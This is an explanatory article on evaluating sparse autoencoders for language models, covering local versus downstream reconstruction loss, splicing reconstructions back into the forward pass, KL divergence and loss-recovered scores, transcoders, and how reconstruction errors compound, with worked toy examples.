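# Downstream reconstruction loss for sparse autoencoders

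## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it reconstruct?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs, use SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise. An SAE is usually trained to reproduce the activation it receives as input. The downstream reconstruction loss instead measures how much the activations of later layers change when the SAE's output replaces the original activation in the language model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

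### One token's path through the model

A GPT-style language model takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its architecture, the decoder-only transformer.

A language model's embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, an old model that a lot of SAE work still uses, each row has 768 numbers. When the model processes "The cat", the row for "cat" becomes the first state of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the vector that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

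The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each block has two parts. Attention reads the residual stream at this position and at all earlier ones, and copies information from them to here. The MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

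$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{here and earlier}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Because the blocks only add, a late block can still use what an early block added, unless a block in between has cancelled it.

Before each part reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. So attention and the MLP receive mostly the direction of the vector and very little of its length. (The length still matters a bit, since a block's output turns a long residual vector less than a short one.)

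After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the next-token probabilities. The computation from token to probabilities is called a forward pass, and any vector along the way is an activation. An SAE is normally applied at one point in the model. In Braun and colleagues' main experiments, that point is the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before block 6, counting from zero.

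### Why single neurons are hard to read

The MLP's neurons are the numbers inside it after the nonlinear function. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is somewhat surprising, because the function acts on each number separately, which is some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for superposition in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The directions that represent the properties must overlap, and a single decoding procedure must still recover each property's value to within a set tolerance. Sparsity makes the second condition possible. A passage is rarely in French, about dogs and full of computer code all at once, so overlapping directions are seldom active at the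 same time.

But a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two properties stored along perpendicular directions, rotated 45° from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both properties, even though there are as many dimensions as properties and the directions don't overlap. With or without superposition, researchers have to find the directions, which aren't known beforehand.

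### The encoder, the decoder and the local loss

SAEs estimate such directions from unlabelled activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) presented the method as a scalable way to separate a model's features from superposition, with a small fraction of the compute used to train the model.

Write $a$ for the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. The encoder computes

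$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $a$: the dictionary of Braun and colleagues starts with 46,080 entries for an activation of 768 numbers. Each entry $z_i$ says how strongly feature $i$ is active, and for any one token nearly all entries should be zero. The decoder then adds up the active directions:

$$\hat a = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_d.$$

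Here $d_i$ is the learned direction of feature $i$, $b_d$ is a constant offset, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. From here on, "feature" means a learned direction together with its activation. Some papers write "latent" instead, to avoid implying that the SAE has found the model's own units. The full set of an SAE's features is its dictionary.

The standard training loss, which involves only the layer where the SAE sits, is

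$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the local error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations. It stands in for the number of active features, which has no useful gradient for training. The sum does have one, and minimising it pushes weakly useful activations all the way to zero. The coefficient $\phi$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The directions $d_i$ all have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction, without changing the reconstruction.

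Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, enforce sparsity directly with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They therefore need no L1 penalty, and their main loss is just the squared error. But every token gets exactly $k$ features regardless of its complexity, which they think is probably suboptimal.

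With either kind of sparsity, the loss depends on the language model only through $a$, so the model's later blocks don't need to run. SAEs typically train on precomputed, shuffled activations, as Karvonen (2025) describes in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*.

### An encoding by hand

Three directions in a plane are enough to show the mechanism. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to illustrate superposition, and it doubles as a tiny SAE. Place three unit directions 120° apart:

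$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.866), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

If the encoder's rows are these same three directions and every bias is zero, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose only the first property is present, with strength 2, so that $a = (2, 0)$. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are spurious values caused by the overlap between directions, and ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. This leaves $z = (2, 0, 0)$, from which the decoder returns $(2, 0)$, an exact copy of $a$.

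If the second property is also present, with strength 1, the activation becomes $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\, 0.866)$ and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder gives $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$ and the decoder gives $(1.5, 0)$. The second feature is 0 instead of 1, the first is 1.5 instead of 2, and the squared error is 0.75. If all three properties are present equally, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that activation from one with no properties present.

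With $\phi = 0.4$, the encoder's code has a loss of $0.75 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. The correct code $(2, 1, 0)$ would reconstruct perfectly and have a loss of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, so training can lower the loss by finding a better encoder. When $\phi$ is above 0.5, the code that leaves out the second property has the lower loss of the two.

### How to score a reconstruction

Mean squared error is the local error averaged over many tokens (some papers also average over the $d$ coordinates). It depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers often convert it to variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the SAE gives an error of 2, the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

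L0 is the average number of features active per token. It is 1 for each of the first two activations worked out above. For real SAEs, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing methods across L0 values from 20 to 200. An accuracy figure means little without its L0, because accurate reconstruction is easier with more features.

The remaining two scores concern the model's predictions. One obtains them by splicing: replacing the activation with its reconstruction and letting the later blocks run on that. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the two whole distributions. With $p$ for the clean model's probabilities and $q$ for the spliced model's,

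$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. If the first token comes next, cross-entropy rises from $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ to $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$, an increase of 0.336. If the second token comes next, cross-entropy *falls* by 0.405, and the splice appears to have improved the model. The KL divergence is $0.7 \ln 1.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.667 + 0.1 \ln 0.5 = 0.085$ whichever token arrives. It equals the cross-entropy increase averaged over the next tokens in the proportions that the clean model predicted, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. (It is not symmetric: swapping $p$ and $q$ here gives 0.092.)

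### Shrinkage and feature splitting

The L1 penalty that makes activations sparse also makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. For a single feature with correct activation $g$, learned activation $z$ and L1 coefficient $\phi$, the loss is $(g - z)^2 + \phi z$, which is lowest at $z = g - \phi/2$. With $g = 2$ and $\phi = 0.4$, the best activation is 1.8. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that Wright and Sharkey derived the same result for an error averaged over $d$ dimensions, where an L1 coefficient $c$ lowers the optimum to $g - cd/2$.

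Trained SAEs also show shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated the rescaling factor that minimises an SAE's reconstruction error. For L1-trained SAEs, the factor was above 1 and grew with the penalty. Gao and colleagues froze the choice of active features and re-optimised only their strengths, which increased on average in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats this test and finds that raising the L1 SAE's activations by nearly a quarter closes 91% of its reconstruction gap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the correction closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage is probably not the only reason that L1 SAEs reconstruct worse.

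Feature splitting is a subtler problem, and TopK does not remove it. As the dictionary grows, one feature tends to divide into several narrower ones. Suppose the toy dictionary gains a fourth direction along $(1.5, 0.866)$, the activation with two properties present. That activation now needs one feature of strength 1.73 instead of the correct two with a total strength of 3. The sparsity penalty at $\phi = 0.4$ drops from 1.2 to 0.69, so training favors the split. The first property is now represented by feature 1 on some tokens and feature 4 on others, although the activations have not changed. At the extreme, a dictionary could hold one entry for every activation in the data. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything about them.

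Splitting might reflect real fine structure in the model, but it doesn't have to. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary over a wide range of penalty weights.

### A close copy can still fail

A low local loss is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue for testing reconstruction, the recovery of known structure and the preservation of behaviour separately. This report concerns the third test. Braun and colleagues object that a feature's contribution to squared error may poorly reflect its importance to the network's performance, so an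 SAE with limited capacity can use much of it on directions that hardly matter.

Suppose the activation is $(10, 1)$ and the later blocks use only the second number (leaving normalisation aside). The reconstruction $(10, 0)$ has a squared error of 1 but loses everything those blocks need, while $(8, 1)$ has a squared error of 4 but preserves it. The local loss is lower for $(10, 0)$ because it doesn't take the later blocks into account. A reconstruction can therefore be close to the activation and still be a poor replacement for it in the model. Would an SAE do better if its training also depended on what the later blocks compute from its output?

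## How is a reconstruction put back into the forward pass, and what is measured then?

A splice runs the later blocks on the reconstruction instead of the original activation. It requires a trained language model, a trained SAE and some text, and it does not change either network's weights.

### The two passes

Take GPT-2 small with an SAE on the residual stream just before block 6, and a passage of 64 tokens, the context length that Gao and colleagues use. The procedure is:

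1. Run the untouched model on the passage (the clean pass). Store the residual stream before block 6 at every position, which gives 64 vectors of 768 numbers. Store the later activations and the next-token probabilities too.
2. Encode and decode each of the 64 vectors separately, which gives 64 reconstructions.
3. Run the model again, and overwrite the 64 vectors with their reconstructions when it reaches block 6.
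4. Let blocks 6 to 11 and the unembedding run as usual (the spliced pass), and compare the results with what step 1 stored.

A hook does the overwriting. It is a function that the program calls whenever the model reaches a chosen point, and it can read or replace the value there. Blocks 0 to 5 compute the same values in both passes, so every difference between the passes arises from block 6 onwards.

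Any preprocessing has to be undone before the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Gao and colleagues subtract each activation's mean and scale the vector to length 1 before passing it to the SAE, so the original mean and length must be restored. Otherwise block 6 would add an output far too large for a vector of length 1.

The splice site also determines how much of the later blocks' input passes through the SAE. A splice in the residual stream sends everything they receive from earlier blocks through the SAE, while a splice at the output of one MLP or attention layer lets the rest of the stream bypass it.

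### Why every position has to change

Suppose the passage begins "The cat sat", and attention in some later block, working at "sat", takes 60% of what it copies from "cat" and 40% from "sat" itself. Write $e_{\text{cat}}$ and $e_{\text{sat}}$ for the reconstruction errors at the two positions. If the attention weights stay fixed (and leaving aside normalisation and the matrix that attention applies to what it copies), the copied vector is off by

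$$0.6\, e_{\text{cat}} + 0.4\, e_{\text{sat}}.$$

If we spliced in the reconstruction only at "sat", the first term would be zero. The SAE could lose all information about the sentence's subject at "sat", and attention would copy it back from the clean vector at "cat". Splicing at only one position can therefore make an SAE look much better than it is.

In a real splice the attention weights also shift, because the model computes them from the same reconstructed vectors. The effect of the errors also depends on how similar they are across positions. Suppose attention averages over 64 positions, each with an error of length 1. The averaged error has length about 1/8 if the errors point in unrelated directions, but length 1 if they all point the same way, for instance because the dictionary lacks a feature that is present throughout the passage, even though the local error is the same in both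 cases.

### Adding the error back

The error term $\varepsilon = a - \hat a$ is the difference between an activation $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$. Adding it to the reconstruction gives $\hat a + \varepsilon = a$, so the later blocks receive the same input as in the clean pass and the model's outputs are the same too, up to rounding.

Keeping the error term is useful for interventions. To test what feature $i$ does, one can set its activation to zero and leave the error term unchanged. The later blocks then receive $a - z_i d_i$, so any change in the output comes from removing that one feature. Without the error term, the change would also include the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

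Exact restoration is not evidence that the SAE is good, because an SAE that always returned zero would have $\varepsilon = a$ and would restore the model just as well. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the activation was $(1.5, 0.866)$ and the reconstruction was $(1.5, 0)$. The error term is therefore $(0, 0.866)$, and the second feature's activation is zero. An intervention that switches off active features can't remove this error term, although the later blocks may depend on it.

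### What the output measures and the later activations can miss

In the earlier three-token example, the splice lowered the cross-entropy in one case by accident. In an average over many tokens, such decreases can cancel increases on other tokens.

KL divergence avoids this cancellation. A coarser comparison, such as checking only the top class, can miss large changes in the output distribution. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) computed an image classifier's output from the correct concept directions but with random importance weights. The top class matched the original model's for 97.5% of images, but on average 86% of the probability would have had to move between classes to restore the original distribution.

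But KL divergence covers only the end of the computation. The spliced model might reach the same probabilities by another route. To check this, one can compare the activations on the way. For a later layer $l$ and a passage of $T$ tokens, the activation distance is

$$D_l = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t^{(l)} - \tilde a_t^{(l)} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $a_t^{(l)}$ comes from the clean pass and $\tilde a_t^{(l)}$ from the spliced one. The downstream reconstruction loss of Braun and colleagues is built from distances of this kind.

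Consider again the activation $(10, 1)$, of which the later blocks use only the second number. Let the next block add three times the second number to the second number, so that the clean pass arrives at $(10, 4)$. And let there be two possible next tokens, with the second number as the logit of one and zero as the logit of the other. The two reconstructions from before then compare as follows:

| Reconstruction | Local error | Result one block later | Distance there | KL divergence |
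| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(10, 0)$ | 1 | $(10, 0)$ | 16 | 0.60 |
| $(8, 1)$ | 4 | $(8, 4)$ | 4 | 0 |

The distance one block later ranks the two reconstructions correctly, and the local error does not. However, the second reconstruction still has a distance of 4 even though it does no harm at all. The reason is that the residual stream carries the original error along. For a splice in the residual stream, with $b_j$ and $\tilde b_j$ for what block $j$ adds in the clean and the spliced pass,

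$$a^{(l)} - \tilde a^{(l)} = (a - \hat a) + \sum_j (b_j - \tilde b_j),$$

where the sum runs over the blocks between the splice and layer $l$. If no later block reacts to the error, the sum is zero and the distance at layer $l$ just repeats the local error.

Neither measure can replace the other, because the distance counts parts of the error that nothing later in the model uses, while KL divergence misses internal changes that don't reach the output. In an extreme case, doubling the last residual vector produces a large distance, but the final layer normalisation removes the change in length, so the logits stay practically the same.

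### Loss recovered and its baseline

A cross-entropy increase of 0.2 is hard to judge in isolation. The usual remedy is to compare it with the damage from removing the activation entirely. Karvonen and colleagues define the resulting score, loss recovered, as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross-entropy of the clean model, $H^*$ that of the spliced model, and $H_0$ that of the model with the activation set to zero (zero-ablation). A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

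Suppose the clean model has a cross-entropy of 3.0, the spliced model 3.5 and the zero-ablated model 13. The score is $(3.5 - 13)/(3.0 - 13) = 0.95$. Even with this high score, the splice does a lot of damage to the language model, because a cross-entropy increase of 0.5 means that the probability of the actual next token has fallen by a factor of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ (in the geometric mean).

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave all of them equal probability would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.8$. The zero-ablated model has a loss of 13, which is worse than uniform guessing. This can happen because the later blocks never receive a residual stream of zeros during training, and when they do, they can confidently predict the wrong tokens. Against this baseline, any reconstruction that avoids such errors gets most of the possible score.

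Suppose an SAE returns the same vector at every position, whatever the text. The later blocks then predict the same distribution everywhere, which can at best match how common each token is. If this gives a cross-entropy of 7.5, the score is $(7.5 - 13)/(3.0 - 13) = 0.55$, so the SAE is credited with recovering more than half of the loss even though it passes on no information about the text. With 7.5 as the baseline instead of 13, this SAE scores 0 and the earlier SAE drops from 95% to 89%.

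The same formula also makes it hard to compare sites. Setting one MLP's output to zero raises the cross-entropy much less than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses the MLP. If zeroing the MLP's output raises the cross-entropy only from 3.0 to 3.2, and an SAE at this site raises it to 3.05, that SAE scores 75%. The SAE in the residual stream scored 95%, even though it increased the cross-entropy ten times as much.

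These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues describe the problem in real SAEs. They note that zeroing the residual stream causes a very high loss, so a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can still score well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, has a loss recovered of 98.2%.

### Loss as pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. When they spliced their 16-million-feature SAE, the same one that scored 98.2%, into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

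They can both be right because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Assume, for illustration, that a model trained with compute $C$ has the loss

$$L(C) = 2 + (C/C_0)^{-0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is the compute of the original model, whose loss is therefore 3.0. A model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of $2 + 10^{0.05} = 3.12$. So an SAE that increases the loss by only 0.12 has undone 90% of the training compute, and against a zero-ablation baseline of 13 it still scores 98.8%. The SAE with an increase of 0.5 and a score of 95% corresponds to $1.5^{-20}$, or about 0.03% of the original compute.

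This measure has a natural unit and doesn't depend on an arbitrary ablation. But it needs a curve relating loss to compute, which means training several models of the same kind with different amounts of compute. Gao and colleagues had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and few other researchers have such a series. Equal loss also doesn't imply equal behaviour. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is probably somewhat worse at most things, whereas a splice could destroy one narrow ability and leave the rest intact.

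### Is there an absolute scale of faithfulness?

Kumar and Ahuja object to output losses more generally. They argue that KL divergence and cross-entropy work well for comparing SAEs but do not measure in absolute terms how faithful a single SAE is. For example, a KL divergence of 0.05 is better than one of 0.08, but it is unclear whether 0.05 is good.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), computes the model's output directly from the explanation. For an image classifier, it calculates each class's logit as the sum of the concept activations, weighted by their importance. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the resulting probabilities and the model's own, which ranges from 0 to 1. An SAE for the image classifier ResNet-50, with 505 features of which 5 were active at a time, had an error of 0.195, meaning that about a fifth of the probability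 would have to move between classes to match the model's output. The SAE still had the lowest error of the seven explanation methods they compared on that task.

A bounded error of this kind can be calculated for any spliced language model, even without Kumar and Ahuja's way of computing the output. For the distributions $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ from the earlier example, it is 0.2. So it is fair to criticize KL divergence for lacking a fixed scale, but not splicing in general. SURF can't replace the splice in the middle of a language model, because it relies on the output being a linear function of the activation. Kumar and Ahuja restrict it to the final layer and leave intermediate layers to future work.

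Another part of their argument is harder to answer. They want the step from explanation to output to be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person would have to do. In a splice, that step is all the remaining blocks of the language model. A low KL divergence is therefore good evidence that the reconstruction keeps the information those blocks need, but it is no evidence that a person who knew the active features could predict the model's output.

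Karvonen and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their benchmark, that the curve of sparsity against fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs, whether fidelity is measured by squared error or loss recovered. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It did slightly worse than other designs on these measures but substantially better at keeping independent concepts in separate features.

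### Splices throughout a recent model

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are more recent than GPT-2. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they measured how much splicing in SAE reconstructions changed next-token loss at each of the 28 layers, in the residual stream, at the MLP output and at the attention output. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and L0 values of 80 and 160.

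In the residual stream and at the MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved towards the end. He and colleagues suggest that the early layers hold simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 mix features more strongly, but don't test this.

SAEs at the attention outputs preserved performance less well than those at the other two sites. This is a bit surprising, because splicing a reconstruction in there leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. The larger dictionary was also less stable than the smaller one at these sites.

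Variance explained was substantial almost everywhere, including in layers where the loss worsened. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the loss. A single cross-entropy figure for "the SAEs of a model", or a result from one layer, would hide most of these differences. The figures are also hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues, because He and colleagues evaluate on contexts of 1,024 tokens, so far more reconstructed positions can influence each prediction.

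### Replacing a computation instead of an activation

The measurements so far use one splice at a time. To trace a computation through the whole model, researchers have to replace many components at once, and they often use transcoders for this. An SAE at the output of an MLP reconstructs that output, so the MLP still has to run first. A transcoder predicts the output from the MLP's *input*, using a few active features, so it can replace the MLP altogether. A transcoder splice therefore tests whether sparse features can compute the MLP's output from its input, which an SAE splice does not test.

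*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same MLPs of an image generator, with identical architectures and training setups. At equal L0, the transcoders had a similar or slightly smaller error in all six comparisons, even though their task is harder.

But replacing even one MLP with an existing sparse version tends to increase a language model's next-token loss significantly, according to *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025). Oldfield and colleagues think this happens because a transcoder with $k$ active features can combine only $k$ directions in its output, whereas the original MLP can combine the directions of thousands of neurons. Their design activates a few whole linear maps instead, and it achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders in four language models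 with up to 3 billion parameters. They treat a similar next-token loss as "some evidence" that the replacement computes what the original did, which seems about right, since such a loss can miss differences between the two.

### How errors compound

With several substitutions, each one adds an error and also receives an input distorted by the earlier ones. Suppose 16 substitutions each add an error of length 1. If the errors are perpendicular, their sum has length 4. If they all point in the same direction, it has length 16, and if each block also enlarges the error that reaches it by 10%, the total is about 36. The individual errors aren't enough to determine which case applies. Training normally uses inputs from the clean model, so it doesn't prepare the substitutes for distorted inputs.

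Mazur and colleagues measured the total effect in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. They trained a transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in its first 16 blocks, which each have one MLP for the image and one for the text. Individually, the image transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained, and the text transcoders left at most about 1%.

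They then replaced all 32 MLPs at once, in all four steps, and compared the final latents with the original model's on 512 prompts. These latents are the compressed form of the image before the model turns it into pixels. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.784, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The images kept their overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

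The other way to handle compounding is to add the errors back. Researchers do this when they study circuits, which are graphs of the features through which a model produces a particular result. They give each reconstruction error its own node alongside the features. Marks and colleagues (2024) include such error nodes for SAEs in their sparse feature circuits. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed circuit tracing with transcoders for large language models, and Mazur and colleagues adapt it to image generation.

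Their *local replacement model* is specific to one prompt and one denoising step. It replaces each MLP by its transcoder plus the stored error, and fixes the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values they had in the clean pass. On that prompt it should reproduce the original model exactly, except for rounding. The results were:

| Replacement for the 32 MLPs | Steps replaced | Mean cosine similarity of final latents |
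| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders only | all four | 0.784 |
| Transcoders plus stored errors | first | 0.985 |
| Transcoders plus stored errors | second | 0.998 |
| Transcoders plus stored errors | third | 0.9997 |
| Transcoders plus stored errors | fourth | 1.0000 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it involves four steps instead of one and also leaves out the errors. In the other rows, the only discrepancies come from rounding, and they grew from block to block but stayed tiny. Discrepancies that entered at the first step were amplified by the three remaining steps of the untouched model until the similarity fell to 0.985, while those that entered at the last step had no later steps to amplify them. Language models don't have denoising steps, so these numbers don't apply to them, but they also feed their own outputs back in when they generate text.

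The stored errors restore the output without making the replacement more interpretable. Mazur and colleagues therefore calculated how much of a feature's input (before the ReLU) came from earlier features and how much from error nodes. Earlier features supplied 84% of the input to text features and error nodes 3.5%, compared with 46% and 30% for image features. Their error nodes also include features that they left out of the graph to save computation. A replacement model can therefore match the original almost perfectly on a prompt even when nearly a third of the input to its image features is not explained by other features in the graph.

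A stored error is also correct only for the activations it was computed on. If an intervention changes an earlier feature, the true error would change too, but the stored one stays the same. Mazur and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by removing individual features in the original model and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. On 30 target features, the average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on how much computation they used to build the graph.

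## How well does local reconstruction error predict the damage downstream?

Measuring the damage from a splice requires running the language model, while computing the local error requires only an activation and its reconstruction. If the local error reliably predicted the damage, there would be little reason to train on anything else. It gave the wrong prediction for the activation $(10, 1)$, where the closer reconstruction did more harm, but that example was invented, and trained SAEs might rarely make such errors.

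### Three losses for one small error

For small errors, the local error, the downstream reconstruction loss and the KL divergence all take the same mathematical form, which makes them easy to compare. (The derivation here is elementary and doesn't come from a particular paper.)

Let $\varepsilon = a - \hat a$ be the error term again, so the spliced pass continues from $a - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the later blocks respond to it almost linearly, and the activation at a later layer $l$ changes by $-A_l\,\varepsilon$. The matrix $A_l$ is the Jacobian of the blocks in between: its entries are the rates at which each number at layer $l$ changes with each number at the splice. The logits likewise change by $-B\varepsilon$, where $B$ is the Jacobian from the splice to the logits. With $n$ later layers, the three losses are

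$$L_{\text{error}} = \varepsilon^\top \varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{down}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_l \lVert A_l\,\varepsilon \rVert^2, \qquad \text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \varepsilon^\top B^\top F B\, \varepsilon .$$

Here $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the Fisher matrix of the softmax, and $p$ holds the clean model's probabilities. The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect on the KL divergence, and changing the logits of very unlikely tokens has almost none. For the earlier distributions $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the approximation gives 0.076, and the exact value is 0.085.

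(Attention mixes positions, so strictly $\varepsilon$ has to stack the errors at all positions of the passage, and the matrices grow accordingly.)

Each loss is a weighted sum of squares. The local error weights all directions equally. The downstream reconstruction loss weights a direction by how much the later blocks amplify it, and the KL divergence weights it by how much it shifts the likely tokens' logits relative to one another.

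Take a single later layer with $A = \text{diag}(4,\, 0.5)$, which multiplies the first number by 4 and halves the second. Let there also be two next tokens, equally likely in the clean pass, whose logit difference changes one for one with the second number and ignores the first. Two errors then compare as follows:

| Error | Local error | Downstream loss | KL divergence (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
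| $(0.5,\, 0)$ | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| $(0,\, 1)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The error that is four times smaller locally is sixteen times larger one layer later. KL divergence reverses the ranking again, because the direction this layer amplifies has no effect on the output. In this example, a unit of local error can produce a downstream loss between 0.25 and 16, so local error predicts downstream loss only to within a factor of 64.

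But an SAE makes many different errors, so we need the average loss. Let $C$ be the average of $\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top$ over all tokens, and let $M$ be the matrix of weights for one of the losses. (The Jacobians depend on the text, so treating $M$ as fixed is another simplification.) The average loss is then $\text{tr}(MC)$. If a better SAE makes the same mixture of errors at half the squared size, $C$ and all three losses halve, so the local error is a perfect proxy. It becomes unreliable when two SAEs make errors in different directions, because their $C$ matrices then differ by more than a scale factor.

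### SAE errors against random errors

Random errors have no preferred direction, so their average downstream damage per unit of squared length is the average of the weights, which in the example is $(16 + 0.25)/2$, or about 8. If an SAE's errors do more damage than random errors of the same length, they must lie in directions to which the later blocks are unusually sensitive.

Gurnee (2024) replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. The experiment used residual-stream SAEs with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation, and 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. Averaged over tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised next-token loss by 2 to 4 times as much. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse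 Autoencoders* (2024) cites this result as showing that SAE errors are "pathological".

Several controls ruled out simple explanations. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, even though L1-trained SAEs return vectors that are too short. When Gurnee kept the original direction and changed only the length to that of the reconstruction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Scaling the reconstruction back to the original length slightly raised the KL divergence. A second set of random vectors, matched to the reconstruction in cosine similarity instead of distance, did about as little damage as the first set.

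Another possible explanation was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might point in similar directions and so cancel less than random ones. To test this, Gurnee repeated the comparison over 16,000 passages, substituting only at position 32. All the KL divergences were lower, but the SAE's was still more than twice the random vector's at that token and at the next one, except for the next token at layer 11.

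The excess damage was also uneven across tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the KL divergence caused by the SAE's reconstruction with the divergences caused by 500 random vectors per token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have a large excess at other layers too. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones. So the average local error can be low even when the reconstruction fails badly on a minority of tokens.

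SAEs on the attention outputs, where a splice replaces much less of the residual stream, looked much better. Their errors caused 0.9 to 1.7 times as much KL divergence as random errors did.

### Was the random baseline fair?

Gurnee offered one explanation that would make the result much less alarming. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the other 500 have no effect on the later blocks. A random error then has half of its squared length in the unused dimensions. An SAE's error lies mostly in the used dimensions, because those are the ones the SAE reconstructs. By the quadratic approximation above, SAE errors would do twice as much damage as random errors of the same length, even if they were random within the used dimensions.

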